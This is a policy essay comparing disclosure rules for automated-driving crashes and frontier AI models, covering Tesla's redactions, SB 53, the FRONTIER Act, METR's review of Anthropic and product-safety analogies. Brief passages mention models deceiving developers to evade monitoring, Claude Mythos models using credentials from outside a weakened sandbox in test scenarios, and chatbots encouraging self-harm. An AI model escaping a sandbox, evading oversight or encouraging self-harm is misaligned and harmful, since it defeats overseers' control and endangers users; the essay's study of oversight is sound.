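Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter of 9 March, sets out the company's legal grounds for confidentiality. It concerns extra data that NHTSA had requested on eight reported crashes, not the published narratives, but Tesla has made similar arguments about the narratives in court. Tesla invokes Exemption 4 and says it customarily keeps such information private, sharing it only with advisers and others bound to secrecy. It also says that release would cause "substantial competitive harm" because the data reveal what its software can do, what its cars record and transmit,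 and how it investigates incidents.

Exemption 4 no longer requires proof of such harm, but an agency can still withhold a record only if it foresees some harm from release, so the argument remains useful to Tesla.

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for records on driver-assistance crashes, and Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. According to ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment*, a Tesla official told the court that rivals could use the data to compare software versions, track how quickly the software was improving and copy the company's methods. The newspaper answered that drivers can already see the software version in their own cars.

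According to The Drive, Tesla also argued that rivals might draw unfair conclusions from preliminary information and use them in their marketing, which it called "disparagement harm". This is a weaker ground for secrecy, because the D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar argument in the case about execution drugs.

On 25 March 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's software versions and narratives, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge found that NHTSA had not justified its redactions of other manufacturers' information, because a company's request for confidentiality, and NHTSA's agreement to it, did not prove that the company normally kept the information private. The judge also found a genuine dispute over whether it would cause harm to disclose whether Tesla's cars had been within their operational design domain, and left that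 question open.

The judge looked at how each company treats its own information, not at what the rest of the industry does, so it made no difference that GM and Ford publish their narratives. It also did not matter that a driver can look up one car's software version, because the newspaper wanted the versions for thousands of crashes together.

The judge also gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, which gave the company reason to rely on secrecy. These past approvals have made the redactions easier to defend. NHTSA could change this by refusing broad claims from now on. The Secretary of Transportation could also use the power to override a manufacturer's objection in fatal crashes.

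Tesla weakened its position about two months after the ruling by releasing the Robotaxi narratives. The release suggests that Tesla can describe a crash in a few sentences without revealing anything it considers valuable. Tesla could reply that driver-assistance narratives contain more technical detail, but it could then bracket that detail, as the order requires, and publish the rest.

### The audit of late reports

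Tesla has filed crash reports late as well as redacting them. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because many of the company's reports described crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The order then in force required a report within one or five days of notice, depending on the crash. Tesla filed some of the late reports in a single batch and others one after another. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

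On 25 September, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 reports and asked Tesla when it had first learned of each crash. It also asked for a history of the outages that had affected Tesla's reporting systems since August 2021. NHTSA had also received potentially more serious allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on, and that Tesla might not have reported them. The agency asked for a list of any such crashes.

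In its letter, NHTSA described the reports as critical to its search for defects and to "the public's ability to obtain safety-critical information". The public can read these questions on the agency's website but may not be able to read all the answers. In November, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response private. Electrek still described the investigation as open in October 2026.

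### Why a count of crashes cannot rank companies

It is tempting to compare Waymo's 697 reports with Tesla's 17 and conclude that Tesla's system is safer. The comparison has the same flaw as a count of drug reports without a count of users. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
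|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 600 | 150 million | 4 |
| Company B | 20 | 1 million | 20 |

Company A has 30 times as many crashes as company B, but company B has five times as many per mile. Even these rates can mislead if one company drives mainly on quiet suburban roads and the other in city traffic.

Driver-assistance counts are also hard to compare because companies differ in how much they know about crashes. Some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes because it is aware of more. Tesla probably has both more driver-assistance mileage than its rivals and better data from its cars, so its 85% share of the reports does not show that its systems are more dangerous, or that they are safe.

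Companies can publish their own mileage and crash rates, but outsiders may not trust these numbers. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA's administrator that criticised "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety figures.

The reports are better suited to finding crashes that need investigation, which is NHTSA's main use for them. An investigator can look into why five Robotaxis drove into stationary objects without a mileage figure.

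### The 2026 review

The order needs periodic approval under federal paperwork rules, and in March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on keeping it for another three years. It received 14 comments from industry, safety groups, state officials and individuals. Most supported the extension but proposed changes.

Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential", though it accepted that some technical specifications deserve protection. It also wanted to close a gap in the definition of notice: a company must report only the crashes it learns about, so one that does not collect crash data from its cars has less to report. Consumer Reports cited a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed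 the data collection to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called. Consumer Reports suggested that any company technically able to monitor its cars should have a duty to find and report their crashes.

Some manufacturers might respond to the suggestion by building cars that transmit less data. But the present rule already has that drawback, and it also makes companies that monitor their cars closely look worse than those that don't.

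Industry's best-documented objections concerned the burden of reporting, and NHTSA had already addressed the main ones in 2025 by ending the one-day deadline and most duplicate reports. On 26 May 2026 the agency announced that it would keep the order unchanged because it believed it had struck the right balance between its need for information and the burden on companies. It considered most of the proposed changes too large for a renewal. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) reports that the agency will keep publishing redacted data monthly and will review companies' confidentiality claims for possible later release.

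## What frontier AI laws publish, keep confidential and allow to be redacted

NHTSA collects reports of automated-driving crashes and publishes them itself. Laws on frontier models mostly have developers publish accounts of their own models on their own websites, while the government receives separate reports that the public doesn't see. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Several bills in Congress would set a national rule, but they differ on what the public should be told.

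### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It provides for five kinds of document.

| Document | Who may read it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's framework for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | Permanently online; the developer publishes major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
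| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Everyone | By the day of release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone may soon die or be badly hurt |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
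| The state's anonymised, aggregated report on incidents | The legislature and the governor | Yearly from 2027 |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

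#### What the public report contains

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

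Developers write the report themselves, as drug companies write their labels, but no California agency has to approve it. The act does not require any particular test or level of detail in the summaries. A developer could perhaps comply by writing that it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons and that the model stayed below the company's threshold, without disclosing how close it came.

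The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A large developer must also comply with its own framework, so it can face a penalty for breaking a promise that goes beyond what the act requires.

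#### Dangerous findings are not incidents

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. They are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth needs no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

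A dangerous-capability finding is not an incident. Suppose a large developer finds that its new model greatly helps untrained volunteers plan how to grow a dangerous virus. If the company releases the model, it must summarise the result in its transparency report. If the result alarms the company so much that it never releases the model, it does not have to write a report, so the public may hear less about the findings that worry developers most than about other findings.

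If the company runs the test six months after release, the act doesn't require it to update the report. The finding could stay private until the company releases a substantially modified version, unless its own framework commits it to publish sooner.

#### Secrecy and redaction

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security.

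California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on public access. The legislature reasoned that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is persuasive while thieves still have a stolen model or a weakness remains unfixed. It is less persuasive a few years later, when the company has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no end date. The yearly report is only a partial substitute. Few companies train models this large, so the state may have to keep its anonymised account vague so that readers can't identify the company involved.

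Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the type of redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send the original to the state, and no official has to check the redactions. This makes the rule weaker than the federal one on automated driving, under which NHTSA received the crash narratives that Tesla withheld from the public. The attorney general could challenge an excessive redaction but would first have to suspect that it concealed something important.

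### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, that the state has opened registration, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline means that officials will learn of an incident up to 12 days earlier than in California, though the public won't necessarily learn of it any sooner.

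Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits address a weakness in California's approach, which doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether it follows its published framework.

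The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is in this category. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. As in California, a worrying test result is not by itself an incident. Regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, and the act does not require them to publish the reports.

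### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national system under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Other AI bills had advanced further, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

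The bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a very large one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test covers companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little, which SB 53's revenue test would leave out of the large category.

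| Document | Who must produce it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, including results of risk assessments | All frontier developers | The report, with redactions, by the day of release |
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The framework, with redactions |
| Yearly audit of whether the developer followed its framework | Large developers | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
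| Outside assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | Very large developers | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Supplemental report that an earlier assessment no longer holds | The outside assessors of very large developers | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident report, within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Nothing directly |
| Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Nothing |

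SB 53 requires only large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, while the FRONTIER Act extends this duty to every frontier developer. However, the duty covers assessments made under a developer's framework, and only large developers must have one, so smaller developers might have nothing to publish. The FRONTIER Act also requires "information relating to" the results, which leaves developers plenty of room to summarise.

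A developer can postpone publishing its transparency report if it supplies the model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. It must instead send the report to the Under Secretary, and publish it once the model is available on ordinary terms.

#### Two standards for redaction

Under section 4, a developer can redact its transparency report, framework or audit to protect a trade secret, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The requirement to send an unredacted copy is the main improvement on SB 53, because it lets an official read the redacted text.

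In the virus example, the company might publish that its model had given untrained volunteers substantial help. It could sensibly redact the laboratory steps on which the model helped most, for public safety, and the details of how its filters block such requests, as risk-prevention mechanisms. It might also redact the size of the effect as a trade secret. That would be much harder to defend, but section 4 provides no procedure for disputing it.

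Section 5, which covers outside assessments of very large developers, is stricter. It allows redactions for similar reasons, and to protect personal privacy, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original in private. A developer that breaks the publication rule risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Journalists and researchers cannot ask for a review, so they would have to persuade one of these officials that a redaction is too broad.

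#### Reports that stay with the government

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does, counting stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The 72 hours run from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The developer files its report through a confidential channel, and the Under Secretary must restrict the reports to staff who need them. State attorneys general may opt in to receive them. Congress and the president would get anonymised, aggregated information once a year, beginning by January 2028.

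Section 5 exempts assessment reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act. Incident reports fall under section 4, which has no such exemption, so a journalist could request one. The Commerce Department would probably invoke Exemption 4 to withhold it. The department would have a stronger case under *Argus Leader* because the reports are submitted through a confidential channel, but it would still have to foresee harm from release.

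Section 5 also cites only FOIA as a whole, although FOIA has since 2009 required new secrecy statutes to cite Exemption 3, which covers such statutes. A requester might use that omission to challenge section 5's exemption, though a judge would probably follow an instruction this plain.

Under the bill, an outside assessor that decides a new capability has invalidated an earlier favourable finding must tell the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. But the bill does not require anyone to publish this supplemental report or correct the earlier one. The public could go on reading the favourable assessment for months, until the next regular one came out.

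#### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The developer can apply for a hearing within 10 days of the order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. A final order requires a written finding that includes its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

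The Secretary of Commerce must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, explaining any redactions, but not provisional orders. Certain congressional committees receive a copy of every order within three days. Customers would notice at once if Commerce stopped a company from selling a model, but if it stopped a company from using an unreleased model internally, the public might not find out for up to 45 days, or might never find out if the provisional order lapsed without a final one.

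This would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful one could lead to prison.

#### The effect on state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the federal bill would displace most of what they do, although lawyers could argue about the word "new". Californians would gain outside assessments and a requirement that developers send officials unredacted copies. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers might survive, since they concern disclosures by employees rather than by the developer.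 The FRONTIER Act has no such protections, which is a serious omission because it invites the public, including employees, to report incidents.

### Two rival proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, directly addresses dangerous-capability findings. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no other sponsor and no step after the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

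Under this bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days to report certain capabilities, whether or not anyone had used them for harm. These include the ability to help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise develop, at a level that could pose serious risks, and the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks. The bill also covers theft of model weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

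The developer need not report behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke a model into evading human control, unless the behaviour suggests that the model would do the same in real use. The bill has no such exception for weapons or cyber capabilities, so the virus result would be reportable even though it came from a test.

The bill would keep these reports from the public by exempting them from disclosure under state records laws and FOIA, citing the correct FOIA paragraph. The Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes the bill's purpose as giving the government the information it needs to act quickly.

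The bill tries to encourage honest reports by limiting how they can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could still use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. The line between preventing a risk and regulating the company is unclear, and the bill gives Commerce no power to suspend a model. An official who learned that a model on sale could help people make a virus might not know what the law allowed.

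Each text would require the following of a very large developer with the virus result, assuming Commerce had designated the model under Moran's bill.

| When the developer gets the result | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it releases the model | Public summary by release day | Public information on the result by release day, with redactions; unredacted copy to Commerce | Report to Commerce within 7 days |
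| Before it decides not to release the model | Perhaps a line in a confidential summary, if the company sees a risk from its own use | The same, plus possible coverage in the published outside assessment | Report to Commerce within 7 days |
| Six months after release | No specific duty | Confidential report from the assessor within 7 days, if the assessor decides that an earlier finding no longer holds | Report to Commerce within 7 days |

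Of the three, only Moran's bill starts the developer's deadline at the finding itself, and it is also the only one that would never make the finding public.

The third proposal came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Unlike assessors under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first, with court review afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording on state laws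 was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment was voluntary, and it gives an idea of how redaction works when an outsider has seen the evidence. The speedup matters for safety because models that help build better models could leave less time to prepare for dangerous ones.

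According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

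METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds broader than improvement on well-specified tasks.

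One main piece of evidence METR could publish was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

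#### The redactions

The terms of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

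Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic has found ways to speed up its research, publishing them could help its rivals do the same, which would add to the risk METR was studying. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage. Readers who can't see the redacted text can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage weighed more in the decision. Under SB 53 or section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would not need the safety reason, because protecting a trade secret is enough to justify a redaction.

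The redactions prevent other specialists from offering their own interpretations of the evidence, though publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it.

METR's right to say how much its conclusions depended on redacted material was valuable. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to describe the character of a redaction and justify it, but not to say whether the published conclusions depend on the redacted material. A reader of a report redacted under those rules might not know whether the missing text was an engineer's name or the main evidence.

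#### Anthropic's August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

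In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

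Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it would probably not count as false under SB 53. But it gave readers a poor idea of what the company believed, because they could reasonably have imagined a figure such as 1.4. Disclosing that the true number might be above two would hardly have helped a competitor. The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions and had the right to publish its view.

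No law required METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal AI use, and the laws in force would not have produced it. For internal use, SB 53 would at most require the company to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any resulting catastrophic risk, which the public could not obtain through a records request. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would examine a very large developer's internal use, and the developer would have to publish their redacted report. Moran's bill covers AI that speeds up AI research, but only if a model has shown this ability "when unprompted". Anthropic could argue that the speed-up METR measured came from models following its researchers' instructions.

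Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, and one said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but that list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

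## Which disclosure rules fit findings of dangerous AI capabilities

Different findings about dangerous AI models call for different disclosure rules. Injury-reporting rules suit chatbots that harm the people who use them. Coordinated disclosure suits findings that could help someone misuse a model, and the rules for posting drug trials suit the results of safety tests. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act would be a poor default for all of these, although giving a developer a few days to correct mistakes in a finding before publication is sensible.

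### The product rules side by side

The table applies the same six questions to each rule, with California's SB 53 in the last row for comparison.

| Rule | What triggers a report? | Who receives it? | When does the public learn? | Who can delay or redact? | What evidence must there be? | What remedy follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC hazard reports | Information that reasonably supports a defect or grave risk | CPSC | When the company agrees or settles, or the Commission votes or files a complaint | The company, by objecting or suing | Reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and fairness | Usually a voluntary recall |
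| SaferProducts.gov | A report of harm or risk from a consumer, doctor or official | CPSC, the maker, then everyone | After about three weeks | The maker, for five more days; a court | The reporter's word | None |
| FDA device reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so | FDA, then everyone | Within about two months | FDA; exempted companies can file summaries | None beyond the report | None directly |
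| Drug labels | A new risk | Doctors and patients | At once if the company acts alone; after about 90 days if it argues | The company, by disputing the wording | Reasonable evidence of causation | A warning |
| Drug trial results | The end of a trial, whatever the result | Everyone | Generally within a year | The company, through how it counts events | The trial itself | None |
| Vehicle defect reports | The maker's decision that a defect affects safety | NHTSA, then owners | Usually when the recall begins | The maker, by putting off the decision | The maker's decision or NHTSA's finding | Free repair, replacement or refund |
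| Vehicle early-warning data | Claims, complaints and field reports | NHTSA | Deaths and injuries on release; most of the rest never | NHTSA, by category | None | None directly |
| Device security guidance | A flaw with an uncontrolled risk | Users | Within 30 days | Companies and agencies, which withhold attack methods | The company's risk assessment | A fix within 60 days |
| Automated-driving crash reports | A serious crash with the system on | NHTSA, then everyone | At the next monthly update | The company, for three fields | Notice of the crash | None directly |
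| SB 53 | A new model; a critical safety incident | Everyone; state officials | By release day; incidents only in a yearly summary | The developer, with no official review | The developer's own assessment | None |

Most of these rules start with an injury, a complaint or a company's judgment that something is wrong, but the duty to post clinical trial results starts when the trial ends, even if the sponsor thinks the drug did well. A company therefore cannot avoid publishing an alarming result by deciding it was harmless, although it can still describe the result misleadingly.

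### How AI findings differ from product defects

A developer can measure a dangerous capability before it harms anyone, so injury reports cannot capture the finding, just as NHTSA's early-warning data could not have revealed the flaw in the Jeep. The capability may also be intended, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can help someone trying to make a weapon. If a rule applied only to defects, the developer could argue that the model worked as designed.

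The people at risk from a dangerous AI capability may never have used the model. Parents who heard that the Rock 'n Play was dangerous could stop putting their babies in it, but people can't protect themselves from an engineered virus by avoiding the model that helped create it. A person who wants to misuse the model has no reason to heed a warning. Disclosure therefore has to reach people who can act, such as the developer's competitors, health agencies and legislators. Publication helps mainly by letting outsiders see whether they have acted.

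Publishing a finding may also help people who would misuse it, and how much it helps them depends on the detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, advises that developers can make general facts about a model's risks public without undermining security, especially if other models have shown the same risks. It recommends handling specific vulnerabilities more carefully and giving advance notice to those who can fix them. The federal agencies made much the same distinction with St. Jude's heart implants.

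Disclosing only that a model can help make a weapon might still draw malicious users to it. This concern is greatest when a developer is the first to find the capability, and weaker once several companies advertise how good their models are at biology.

Few companies train frontier models, so anonymised summaries work badly. The FDA can publish totals from millions of adverse-event reports without exposing any one company. But if a state reports that one of six large developers lost its model weights, readers will guess which one, and the other five may suffer. Legislators may learn almost nothing from a vaguer summary. Naming the company after a short delay would be fairer to its competitors and more useful to everyone else.

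The remaining difference is that a developer running a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, much as the mobile network blocked the long-range route into the Jeeps without waiting for owners. Anthropic adjusts its models' safeguards in this way. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), when the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older model answers instead.

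Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall the copies, and users can run them without the developer's filters. A finding that such a model has dangerous capabilities is most valuable before release, since afterward it can only help people prepare.

### Three findings to test the rules

The weapon finding comes from Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of Anthropic's next threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable, with filters on dangerous biology, to everyone. It gave only vetted people and organisations direct access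 to Mythos, which has looser filters.

The self-harm finding concerns chatbots. Press reports describe people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in one, and families have sued, alleging inadequate safeguards. Suppose a developer receives such a lawsuit about one user's death.

The sandbox finding comes from Anthropic's November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Pogorelec reported. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to confine a model, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

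If each rule covered AI models, the public would learn the following.

| Rule | Help towards a weapon | A user's death after chatbot use | Sandbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC hazard reports | Probably nothing unless the Commission voted to publish | Perhaps a warning about chatbots in general; the company's name later | Probably nothing |
| SaferProducts.gov | Nothing unless an outsider reported the risk | A relative's account, about three weeks after filing | Nothing |
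| FDA device reports | Nothing before an injury | The product's name and a description, within about two months | Probably nothing |
| Drug labels | A warning to users, if the evidence was strong enough | A warning, once there was reasonable evidence of causation | Probably nothing |
| Drug trial results | A summary of the test, within a year | Nothing, unless the company had run a study | The rates for each model, within a year |
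| Vehicle defect reports | Nothing, if the developer saw no defect | A notice to every user, once the developer decided there was a defect | Nothing, if the developer saw no defect |
| Vehicle early-warning data | Nothing | The claim, after the next quarterly report | Nothing |
| Device security guidance | The risk and interim protections, within 30 days | Nothing | A notice to customers within 30 days, if the risk was uncontrolled |
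| Automated-driving crash reports | Nothing | Basic facts at the next monthly update, perhaps without the narrative | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A summary by release day | Nothing | A summary by release day, if it formed part of a catastrophic risk assessment |

SB 53 already works as well for the weapon finding as any of the product rules. Product law would add more when a finding comes after release or concerns a model the developer never releases. The public would learn nothing about the user's death under SB 53, but would eventually learn something under most of the product rules.

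### Injury reports for harm to users

The FDA's reporting rule for medical devices best fits the death of a chatbot user. The developer would have to report the death without waiting for a court to settle the cause, and the public would see the product's name. Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, parents might learn only that some teenagers had died after confiding in chatbots, without learning which chatbots were involved.

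The injury report should come first, because a vehicle-style notice depends on a decision that the product is defective, and General Motors showed how long a company can avoid making that decision. A notice could follow the report, and the developer of a hosted chatbot could message every user and change the model the same day.

Reports of deaths would reveal only a small part of the problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on news reports, for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The search found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The paper also estimates how many such conversations American users had, based on company statements and usage data.

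| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds while their share fell by almost half. Someone looking only at the number would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, although each conversation had probably become safer.

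The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to other companies' chatbots. They also used OpenAI's figures for bad replies in "challenging" conversations, which probably makes the totals too high. In their model, the probability that use had grown while the harm per conversation had fallen was only about 59%.

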